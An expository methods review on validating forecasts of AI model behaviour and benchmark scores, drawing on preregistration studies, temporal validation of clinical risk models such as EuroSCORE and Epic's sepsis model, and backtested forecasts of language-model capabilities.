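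If the training data include the game but not the criterion, scores may rise while conduct stays the same, so a measure that used to work may stop working. If the criterion is also a published test, such as a simulated marketplace, a useless measure can start to look valid. Suppose ten older models cooperate in 50% of rounds on average and break 20% of their agreements in the simulation. Ten newer models, trained on text about both tests, cooperate in 80% of rounds and break 10% of their agreements. Within each group, the two rates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 15 and 5 percentage points. Across all 20 models, the correlation is −0.5, which is statistically significant but due entirely to the difference between old and new models. Researchers can check for this by calculating the correlation within each generation, or by writing new versions of both tests after the models'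 training data ends.

Developers can also tune a model to a measure they know. A company that trains its model on the public version of a game may raise the score without changing how the model treats sellers. The training might also make the model more cooperative in general, and then the higher score would be accurate. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the score alone, so they need to test the model in situations the company did not train it for.

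Choosing among versions of a model can distort a score even without such training. Suppose a company has ten equally cooperative candidate models, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company releases the candidate with the highest score, that score will on average be about 8 points too high. Hofman and colleagues warn machine learning researchers about the similar mistake of repeatedly adjusting a model after seeing how it does on the test data. The score then no longer estimates how the model will do on new cases.

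### What registration can fix

Preregistration counters many of these problems because researchers commit to their choices before they know which ones would favor their hypothesis. If they register one game, one criterion and one analysis, and follow the plan, the false-positive rate returns to about 5%. They can still run the other 17 tests, but readers will know that those were exploratory.

Predictive studies need some freedom to develop a prediction rule, so Hofman and colleagues propose registering them in two stages. Before fitting anything, researchers register the question, the outcome, the possible predictors, the rules for filtering data, the measure of success and the baselines. They then develop their rule on the training data and, before opening the test data, register the finished rule, any changes to the first plan, and whether they have already had access to the test data.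 For a cooperation measure, the first registration would describe the games and the criterion, and the second would give the exact formula for turning scores into forecasts.

Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six doctoral students in machine learning, who had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables. Several needed reminders to commit to specific choices, and one wanted to register two different framings of the problem. One student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data, even though they had just used a procedure designed to prevent this.

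Evidence that registration reduces false positives is mixed. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared parapsychology experiments on a registry at the University of Edinburgh with unregistered experiments from the same journals. The experimenters had found support for 16% of the registered hypotheses and 46.6% of the unregistered ones. If psychic abilities don't exist, all of these are false positives, and even 16% is about three times the rate expected at a 5% significance threshold. Wiseman and Watt caution that the two groups may differ in other ways and that registration does not correct faults such as poor randomization. Selective publication may also explain part of the gap, since the registered group included results posted only on the registry.

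*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies in mainstream psychology with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and found that the proportion of positive results was no lower in the preregistered group. Wiseman and Watt suggest that the amount of scrutiny may explain why this result differs from the Edinburgh one. The Edinburgh administrators review every confirmatory plan and ask for changes to almost all of them, while researchers using large psychology registries are mostly left to check their own. This explanation is plausible, but the two comparisons differ in too many other ways to show whether it is right.

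### Vague plans, private looks and poor measures

A plan that leaves the main choices open provides little protection against fitting results after the fact. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 38 plans behind early articles with a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. The researchers excluded 11 plans, four because they could not clearly identify the final version and seven because the plan lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis.

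Researchers also depart from adequate plans. Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans in every respect that Claesen and colleagues checked, one disclosed all its departures, and 24 had at least one undisclosed departure. The undisclosed departures most often concerned the analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). Many departures are harmless, and some improve a study. Researchers can also amend a plan openly, as Williams and colleagues did in their GPT-5.4 study. But an undisclosed exclusion can determine the result of a study of 20 models, even if it would hardly matter in a study of 500 participants.

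Medical researchers have been registering studies for longer, and they have similar problems. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) reviewed 89 articles, nearly all on medical research, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. That range includes changes the researchers disclosed, so it doesn't measure concealment.

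A time stamp shows when researchers registered a plan, but not what they already knew. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 92 of 559 trials (16.5%) were registered after the study was complete. The dates revealed the problem in those trials, but it could easily stay hidden in studies of AI models, because a researcher can run a whole study on released models in a few days, choose the version that works, register it and run it again. This is another reason to register forecasts before a model's release.

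Public registration also creates a problem specific to AI. If researchers publish their exact prompts before a model's release, its developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Some registries solve this by letting researchers deposit a time-stamped plan and keep it private for a while. But Nosek and colleagues point out that researchers who can keep plans private forever can reveal only the successful ones. An embargo with a fixed end date would avoid both problems.

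A study can follow its plan perfectly and still test the wrong thing. Hofman and colleagues give the example of a registered metric that is a poor proxy for success in deployment. Likewise, registering a count of broken agreements based on sellers' complaints doesn't make the count more accurate.

### The need to explore

One objection to fixing a plan in advance is that researchers don't yet know which games are worth testing. They have to look at data to find out, and a strict plan might lock them into a bad first guess. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also argues that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration, and that registration can even harm it. This is a fair point about validity, since someone who runs 18 tests, reports them all and corrects for their number has done nothing wrong. In practice, though, outsiders have to trust that only 18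 tests were run.

In reply to the first objection, Nosek and colleagues say that preregistration allows exploration and only requires researchers to label it. They recommend splitting the data, exploring one part while the other stays sealed, and registering the resulting predictions before opening the sealed part. If data are too scarce to split, they think slower progress is unavoidable.

Data on AI models are scarce, so holding some back weakens the test. If the true correlation is 0.4, a single test on 41 models has about a 74% chance of detecting it, but a test on 20 models kept unseen until then has only about a 42% chance. Because companies keep releasing new models, researchers can instead explore all 41 existing ones, register the game and rule that look best, and test them on the next releases.

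## Temporal validation in clinical prediction

Doctors have used formulas to forecast patient outcomes for decades, and medical statisticians have developed detailed methods for testing those formulas on later cases. A clinical prediction model, or risk model, uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days. A formula that uses a cooperation score to forecast broken agreements is the same kind of prediction rule.

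Researchers publish thousands of risk models a year (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*), but they test few of them on new patients. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 101 clinical prediction rules for children. Researchers had tested only 17% of them on new patients in one setting and 8% in varied settings.

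### From random splits to new hospitals

Medical researchers distinguish types of validation by how much the test patients differ from those used to develop the model.

| Type | Patients in the test | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The original group, split at random or resampled | Only chance |
| Temporal | Later patients at the same hospitals | Treatments, the mix of patients, record-keeping |
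| Geographic | Patients at other hospitals or in other countries | Also local equipment and habits |
| Domain | A different kind of patient or care, such as children instead of adults | Almost everything |

A random split is a weak test because both parts of the data contain patients from the same period, with the same doctors and machines. It can reveal overfitting, which means that a formula has fitted chance patterns in its own data, but not whether the formula will still work when circumstances change.

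Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for predicting cumulative live birth rates*, tried both kinds of split on the same data. They used records of 7,773 egg retrievals at a fertility center in Nanning, China, from January 2019 to June 2024, to forecast whether each would lead to a live birth. In the random split, the birth rate was 34.6% in both parts. The c statistic, or AUC, was 0.762. This statistic is the chance that a patient with the outcome has a higher forecast than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

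For the temporal test, Fu and colleagues trained the model on 6,166 retrievals from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on the 1,607 later ones. The c statistic fell to 0.712. The birth rate was 36.2% in the earlier group and 28.7% in the later one. Part of this difference may be due to shorter follow-up, since some of the later patients still had frozen embryos to use.

The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, rose from 0.185 in the random test to 0.196 in the later one. Always forecasting the overall rate would have scored 0.226 and 0.205, so the model's advantage over that simple forecast shrank from 18% to 4%. Fu and colleagues describe the later forecasts as well calibrated, which is hard to reconcile with the Brier scores, because the loss of discrimination alone would normally have reduced the advantage only to around 11%.

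Fu and colleagues already had all the outcomes when they began, so their test was temporal but not prospective. Cowley and colleagues say that validation studies should ideally enroll new patients, but can use existing data if the quality is good enough. Fu and colleagues had also chosen their algorithm from six candidates by comparing them on a random sample from the whole period. The later patients therefore influenced the choice of algorithm, even though they were not used to fit the formula for the temporal test.

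### An external validation, step by step

Temporal, geographic and domain validation are all forms of external validation and follow the same procedure. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model uses eight predictors and was developed on data from 2,188 patients in the western United States, who were part of a large drug trial. Riley and colleagues tested it on the trial's other 38,642 patients.

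Researchers first freeze the prediction equation. Refitting it to the new patients and checking whether the coefficients look similar would not test any forecasts.

They then define the new group, or cohort, which should resemble the patients for whom doctors will use the model. Riley and colleagues recommend a checklist called PROBAST, and several of its questions concern time. One is whether every predictor was available when doctors would use the model. A model meant for use before surgery, for example, can't rely on what surgeons find during the operation. Another is whether the interval between measuring the predictors and determining the outcome was appropriate. The checklist also covers whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. Similarly, in a study of cooperation, whoever decides whether an agent broke an agreement shouldn't know the agent's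 test score.

Next, researchers compute a forecast for each patient and compare it with the outcome. The heart attack model discriminated well, with a c statistic of 0.81.

To measure calibration, they convert each forecast probability p to the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. They then fit two equations to the new outcomes:

logit(actual risk) = α + logit(p)

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(p)

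The calibration intercept α shows whether the forecasts are too low overall (α above 0) or too high (α below 0). The calibration slope b should be 1. If it is below 1, the forecasts are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low.

Suppose a model forecasts a 10% risk for 100 patients and a 40% risk for another 100, and the outcome then occurs in 20 patients in the first group and 30 in the second. The model forecast 50 events and 50 occurred, so the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is exactly 1 and α is 0. But the slope is far too low:

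b = [logit(0.3) − logit(0.2)] / [logit(0.4) − logit(0.1)] = 0.539 / 1.792 = 0.30

If instead the outcome had occurred in about 5% of the first group and 25% of the second, the odds in both groups would be half the forecast odds. The slope would then be 1 and α would be ln(0.5), or −0.69. Researchers need both the slope and α because either can look perfect when the other is poor.

The heart attack model had an O/E ratio of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. Its forecasts were accurate up to a risk of about 15% and too high above 20%. Riley and colleagues warn that the common plot of average results for ten equal groups of patients would have hidden most of this error, because nine of the groups had forecasts below 20%. They recommend plotting a smooth curve over the whole range.

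Finally, researchers ask whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm. They choose a threshold t, the risk at which doctors would act, and calculate the net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

In the invented example, doctors with a threshold of 25% would treat the 100 patients whose forecast is 40%. Thirty of them need the treatment and 70 don't, so the net benefit is 0.15 − 0.35 × 1/3, or 0.03. Treating everyone or no one would give 0, so the model is useful despite its poor slope. With a threshold of 35%, doctors would treat the same patients, but the net benefit would be −0.04 because the group's actual risk of 30% is below the threshold. They would do better to treat no one. Poor calibration is therefore most harmful when the errors are close to the decision threshold.

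### Overfitting or the passage of time?

A model can fail a temporal validation even if nothing has changed over time. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting axillary reverse mapping lymph node metastasis*, studied breast cancer patients at a hospital in Jinan, China. Surgeons want to spare the lymph nodes that drain the arm, because removing them can cause lasting swelling, but cancer may have spread to them. Kong and colleagues built a seven-predictor model from 142 patients and applied it unchanged to 54 later patients.

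The c statistic fell from 0.934 to 0.826. Calibration was much worse, with an intercept of 0.79 and a slope of 0.33. The model predicted about 12 cases of spread, and 16 occurred.

Kong and colleagues call this calibration drift, but overfitting seems at least as likely. The later patients had the same operations at the same hospital, starting only six months after the first group ended, and were largely similar apart from being slightly younger. The first group had only 33 cases of spread, fewer than five per predictor, while Cowley and colleagues recommend at least ten per predictor. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, note that overfitted models often have slopes below 1. Researchers can separate the two explanations by first estimating the slope through internal validation. Any further decline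 in later patients is then better evidence of drift, if there are enough of them. A common rule is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and Kong and colleagues had 16 and 38.

### How strong is a split by date?

Binuya and colleagues reviewed 70 papers of methodological guidance. Some call temporal validation a weak form of external validation because the two groups are separated only by time, and one treats it as another way of splitting a dataset. Several consider domain validation the strongest form of external validation. Fu and colleagues call temporal validation a stringent and realistic test. Both descriptions make sense if we place temporal validation between internal and external validation, because it is harder to pass than a random split and usually easier than a test in another country.

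The value of temporal validation also depends on what researchers want to know. A hospital that plans to use a model only on its own future patients learns more from testing it on its own recent patients than on children on another continent, even if the children would be a harder test. The difficulty of a temporal test depends on how much changed between the two periods, which the dates alone don't show. Little may change at a hospital in six months, but a new treatment can alter a patient's prospects within weeks.

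### Why validation is never finished

Van Calster and colleagues argue that passing such tests doesn't make a model "validated", because a single study shows only how well the model performed in one place and period. They give three reasons why performance elsewhere will differ.

First, patients differ between settings. When researchers tested models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centers, 26% of patients at specialized cancer centers had malignant tumors, compared with 10% at the others. Discrimination also tends to be lower among similar patients, because the model's forecasts for them are close together. In a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median c statistic fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data, and Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to the new patients being more alike.

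Second, measurements vary. One AI system predicted hip fractures from X-rays with a c statistic of 0.78. The c statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex and other personal characteristics. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when the patients also matched on factors such as scanner type and the urgency of the order. Much of the system's apparent performance came from the circumstances in which hospitals took the images.

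The third reason is that patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time, so every model eventually becomes too inaccurate to use, though usually nobody knows when.

No amount of testing could meet this standard, but Van Calster and colleagues argue that good results from dozens of varied places would still be reassuring, even without a guarantee for the next one. They want researchers to measure how much performance varies instead of declaring a model valid because its c statistic exceeds 0.7. Collins and colleagues cite this argument in TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of risk models, and write "evaluation" instead of "validation". They chose the word partly because machine learning researchers often use "validation data" for the data on which they tune a model.

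### Calibration drift

Calibration drift is a gradual loss of calibration over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which Davis and colleagues developed several models, including logistic regression and neural networks, to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. They developed the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. Discrimination stayed fairly stable, with c statistics around 0.75. But the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

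EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in the hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| O/E ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

EuroSCORE's forecasts rose because the patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Deaths still fell, probably because surgery, anesthesia and aftercare had improved. The c statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so EuroSCORE still distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. But a hospital with an average death rate in 2011 could have used the old formula to claim that it was saving almost two-thirds of the patients expected to die.

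Forecasts can also become wrong because people act on them. Suppose a model forecasts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and their doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Twenty patients will have the outcome instead of 40, and the model will appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, even though using it protected 20 people. Van Calster and colleagues consider this problem particularly difficult, because nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

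### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers then found c statistics for the model ranging from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

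Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several possible causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise without giving them new information. The formula was also the same everywhere. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a regression with static coefficients.

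Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Software computed the scores every 15 minutes during ordinary care, before anyone knew which patients would develop sepsis. The old version kept running silently, which gave the researchers a baseline on the same patients.

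| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| c statistic, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, but at least about three-quarters of the patients it flagged still did not develop sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed greatly between sites. Doctors at the University of Michigan would have to respond to scores of 14 or more on the 100-point scale, while those at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait for a score of 37. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold.

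Wong and colleagues calculated each site's threshold from the outcomes, so this part of the study was not prospective. This method is fair for comparing the two versions, but a hospital that sets its threshold in advance can't count on catching exactly 60% of cases.

### Recalibrating, refitting and monitoring

Cowley and colleagues recommend updating a model that does poorly on new patients, although researchers are often tempted to build another one. They argue that the new data are often much scarcer than the original data, and that starting again discards the findings of the first study.

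The smallest update adds the intercept α to every forecast on the logit scale, which corrects a general shift in risk. The next step up, logistic recalibration, also uses the slope. In the invented example, the two groups give a = −0.73 and b = 0.30, so the updated formula is:

new logit = −0.73 + 0.30 × old logit

This turns forecasts of 10% and 40% into the observed 20% and 30%. It can't improve discrimination, because patients stay in the same order as long as b is positive. If the predictors have gained or lost importance, researchers have to refit some or all of the coefficients or add new predictors. These larger updates need more data and bring back the risk of overfitting. Binuya and colleagues describe a testing procedure for choosing the most conservative update that significantly improves the fit.

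Some researchers update models continuously and give data from earlier patients less weight. Binuya and colleagues found little guidance on how to validate a model that keeps changing. Cowley and colleagues recommend testing even simple updates on new patients.

Hospitals can only correct drift that they notice. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that a widely used sepsis algorithm produced extra alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care. One way to detect drift, described in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, is to track discrimination and calibration separately over time. A hospital that monitored only the c statistic, a measure of discrimination, would have missed most of EuroSCORE's decline.

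### A few AI models instead of thousands of patients

Evaluators of AI models can adopt much of this directly, including the calibration intercept and slope and the practice of updating an old formula before building a new one.

AI evaluators can't match the sample sizes of clinical studies. The University of Michigan contributed 32,642 hospital visits to the Epic study in four months, 1,345 of them with sepsis. An evaluator may see only a handful of important new AI models in a year. Each model may make thousands of agreements with sellers, but these all come from one model, much as thousands of patients can come from one hospital.

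Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that forecast deaths from COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, the largest with more than 25,000 people. On average, there were 0.65 deaths for each one forecast. But for a new group, the 95% prediction interval for this ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might forecast about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. Adding patients to the same 24 groups would not have removed this uncertainty.

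By a rough calculation, five new AI models are too few to estimate the slope usefully. Suppose the true slope is 1, and the models' actual rates deviate from the forecasts by about as much as the forecasts differ from one another on the logit scale. The standard error of the slope is then 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five models. The 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.6, so the evaluator couldn't tell a perfect measure from a useless one. With 50 models, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.3. Forecasts that are too high or too low overall are easier to detect. If the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, five models would be enough to detect that the odds of a broken agreement were about twice as high as forecast, but not that they were 30% higher.

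Developers can train an AI model on the test or alter their whole training method between versions, whereas patients don't change to get a better risk score. A temporal test on later AI models may therefore span a much bigger change than a year at one hospital, and a measure could fail suddenly instead of drifting. The agents that a deployed model meets can also change. Developers may act on the forecasts, just as doctors do. If a company retrains a model because its cooperation score was low, and the released version then keeps its agreements, the original forecast will look wrong. Evaluators can avoid this error by retesting the released version and basing the forecast on the new score.

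## Testing forecasts on later model generations

Evaluators can test a prediction rule on later AI models much as hospitals test a risk model on later patients. The evaluators fit the rule on models released before a cut-off date and apply it, unchanged, to those released afterwards. They must also use only the earlier models to estimate anything else from data, such as the averages that fill in missing scores.

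The large studies that have tested forecasts on later models concern ability, such as how many mathematics problems a model can solve. A cooperation rate measures a disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when it has other options. The ability studies show how to hold out models by release date and what can go wrong, but they don't show that anyone can forecast cooperation.

### Relatives on both sides of the split

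AI models come in families, and a new version may be only a light revision of the last one. If researchers split the models at random, closely related models will often end up on opposite sides of the split. Here is an invented example covering one year and two families, Alder and Birch.

| Release | Model | Broken agreements | Random split | Split at the end of June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Alder 1 | 10% | Fit | Fit |
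| March | Birch 1 | 30% | Test | Fit |
| May | Alder 1.1 | 11% | Test | Fit |
| August | Birch 1.1 | 29% | Fit | Test |
| October | Alder 2 | 25% | Fit | Test |
| December | Alder 2.1 | 24% | Test | Test |

Suppose a rule ignores test scores and copies the rate of the most similar version in the fitting group. In the random split, it is wrong by only one percentage point for each of the three test models. But it predicts Birch 1, from March, by copying Birch 1.1, from August, which nobody could have done in March. In the split by date, the same rule is wrong by 14 points for Alder 2 and 13 points for Alder 2.1, and its average error is about 9 points. Only the split by date shows that the rule can't anticipate a new generation.

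Splitting by date only partly solves the problem, because Birch 1 and Birch 1.1 still fall on opposite sides of the split. Using Birch 1 to predict its successor is legitimate, since a company would have that information too, but a correct forecast for Birch 1.1 is weak evidence for the measure. Researchers can report results for new families separately and require the measure to beat a baseline that copies the predecessor's result. They should also treat Alder 2 and Alder 2.1 as little more than one case.

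### Formulas printed in May 2024

Early studies often held out the most powerful models instead of the newest ones. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used 11 model architectures in 36 sizes. Its predictions of average benchmark scores had a mean error of 6 percentage points for models with up to ten times more effective training compute than those used for fitting. Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict than averages.

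Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, started with 77 public models from 21 families. A model's scores on eight standard benchmarks largely rise and fall together, so they used principal component analysis to condense the scores into three weighted sums, which kept about 97% of the variation between models. The first sum, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. The other two emphasized reasoning and programming. Ruan and colleagues then predicted a model's accuracy on a more complex task from the three sums:

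logit(accuracy) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

As with a cooperation measure, researchers have to test a new model before they can forecast anything about it.

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas on the 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama-2-7B and tested them on the other 30. This put Llama-2-7B in the fitting group and the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters in the test group. Some models in the fitting group were also newer than models in the test group. For example, the fitting group included the smallest Qwen1.5 model, from 2024, while the test group included the largest original Llama model, from 2023.

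Ruan and colleagues made some choices when they could already see the outcomes. They used three sums partly because that number worked best in most of their experiments, and they lowered the cut-off for arithmetic tasks because the usual one made the test too easy. They disclosed both choices, and both are sensible, but a reader can't tell how much these choices improved the results.

Ruan and colleagues registered the formulas for use on future models to find out whether they fitted existing models too closely. They printed 11 complete formulas in the first version of the paper, dated 17 May 2024. Four were for tasks that only larger models had seemed able to do, two were for agent benchmarks, and five were for mathematics and reasoning tasks with different prompting methods. They promised to score the formulas, without refitting them, on models developed after May 2024 and to publish the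 results four months later.

One formula forecast accuracy on grade-school word problems when the model answers without reasoning step by step. Each name in it stands for a benchmark score between 0 and 1:

logit(accuracy) = 1.52 MMLU + 1.33 ARC-C + 1.28 HellaSwag + 0.76 Winogrande + 0.13 TruthfulQA + 0.24 XWinograd + 2.08 HumanEval − 6.16

HumanEval, a programming test, has the largest weight, followed by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Anyone with a new model's seven scores can calculate the predicted accuracy and check it without having to interpret the forecast.

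The third version, from September 2024, reports results for 20 more models from eight families, all released after May and by 1 September. These include Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, and bring the total to 97. On the tasks with different prompting methods, Ruan and colleagues describe the registered forecasts as reasonable and more accurate than forecasts based on training compute. They say the forecasts for prompting without step-by-step reasoning were "a bit off", though the models still followed the general trend.

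Ruan and colleagues also present a second set of results as preregistered, for three harder benchmarks from a newer public leaderboard. These results are encouraging, but they come from an ordinary holdout test. The researchers had to fit new formulas and choose new cut-offs for these benchmarks, so the results don't test anything fixed in May. They also left out the leaderboard's other three benchmarks, two because existing models barely scored on them and one because it was too easy to predict.

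Even the 11 registered formulas changed between the two versions. According to the change log, Ruan and colleagues fixed a "minor issue" in July 2024. The third version prints the corrected coefficients but still describes the formulas as those registered at the initial release. The correction hardly matters for the word problems. For Qwen1.5-72B, for example, both formulas give an accuracy of about 23% or 24%. The formula for questions in Persian changed more, with the weight on programming falling from 2.88 to 1.55. Ruan and colleagues were open about the fix, but a reader has to go back to the first version to see what they had predicted in advance.

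### Thousands of models and four periods

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built their study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, around release periods. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with 2,400 new ones to study how well the best models do on a benchmark, given the computing power developers used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In post-training, the shorter stage that follows, developers teach the model to follow instructions and adapt it to particular uses.

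Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. If z is the logarithm of the pretraining compute, the curve is:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β can't be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute rises. They fitted the boundary so that 98% of models at each level of compute would score on or below it.

The researchers divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the others were the three quarters up to March 2025. They fitted each curve on one period and tested it on the next, which gave three tests per benchmark. They compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they did not extrapolate to larger models.

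On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models on or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. These four cover expert knowledge, difficult science questions and two kinds of reasoning. This is good evidence that later models did not quickly overtake the curves, but a curve can be within 2 points and still be inaccurate. If 4% of models are above it, twice the intended share, the error is only 2 points. A curve that is far too high can never be off by more than 2 points, because at most 100% of models can be below it.

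Zhang and colleagues therefore also used pinball loss, a scoring rule that penalizes a curve for being too high or too low. On later models, the S-shaped curve had a loss about 21% lower than a baseline that drew the same boundary for every model regardless of compute. Its average error in coverage was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. A cruder method, which divided the models into groups by compute and drew one boundary for each group, had almost the same loss as the curve, so the curve's exact shape added little beyond the benefit of accounting for compute.

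Mathematics was the main exception. More of the later models than expected scored above the old boundary, especially in the earliest test. Zhang and colleagues separately estimated, from model size and release date, that the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models on the hardest problems rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of their data. Some of the apparent progress on mathematics tests could come from training on the questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with a newer competition, AIME 2025, and found no clear sign that models released after it did unusually well on it (p = 0.15). But they compared those results with scores on an older mathematics test, so they couldn't tell whether the older scores were themselves inflated.

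The ICML 2026 abstract of *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* mentions only mathematics as an exception to the forecast. The full paper reports that instruction following also departed from it, to a lesser extent. The instruction-following benchmark, IFEval, is probably the closest of the six to a behavioral measure, since it tests whether a model does what a user asks.

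Zhang and colleagues also tested the old curves on the 2,400 models they had evaluated themselves, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The curves still lay above the best of these models on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. For models released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, they plotted new versions of old families separately from new families, which is one way to deal with related models appearing on both sides of a split.

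Such a boundary is useful for planning, but it doesn't predict what a particular model will do. A company may learn that few models with its training budget will exceed 70% on some test, but its own model might still score 40%. A company whose agent will sign contracts needs a forecast of that agent's behavior.

### Six methods and a forecast for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how well AI agents will write software, find security flaws and do machine learning research. It first compares six forecasting methods by backtesting, which means applying a method to past data as if the later results were still unknown.

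The methods predicted a model's benchmark score from either its training compute or its release date. Some predicted the score directly, while others first predicted an overall measure of ability and derived the score from it. This measure was either an Elo rating, based on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, or the first principal component of the model's other benchmark scores.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it on the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. They counted errors only for frontier models, those that had set a new record at the time. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

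| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked better than compute when combined with either overall measure. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects both growing compute and better training methods. They chose the second-best method, which uses release date and Elo rating, because almost all leading models have a public rating while many lack the other benchmark scores. They don't report how well a forecast of no change would have done.

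For the agent benchmarks, they made two kinds of forecast. One was for a simple setup that gives the model a few basic tools, and the other was for the best setups that anyone had published. The difference was large when they wrote. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with their simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. In early 2025, they published these forecasts for January 2026:

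| Benchmark | Simple setup | Best setups |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert = 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

These forecasts were made almost a year ahead, but the paper's list of contributions gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified instead of 54% and 87%. The difference is small, but after a result of 86%, a grader could call the forecast too high or too low depending on which figure they used.

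In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the benchmark) and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

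The benchmark has 500 problems, and at least 82 of them have faulty tests. An agent that failed those 82 and passed all the others would score 83.6%. To reach the forecast of 87%, it would have to pass some of the faulty tests, perhaps because it had seen the expected answers. Neither a score of 87% nor a lower one would therefore show whether the forecast was right about the agents' ability. Pimpale and colleagues fixed their prediction well in advance, but they had no control over the quality of the tests used to check it.

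The RE-Bench forecast has a different weakness, which is that it is hard to prove wrong. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. They were right to give a wide interval with so few data, but hardly any outcome before 2033 could count against it. The interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified, from October 2025 to September 2027, was much easier to prove wrong.

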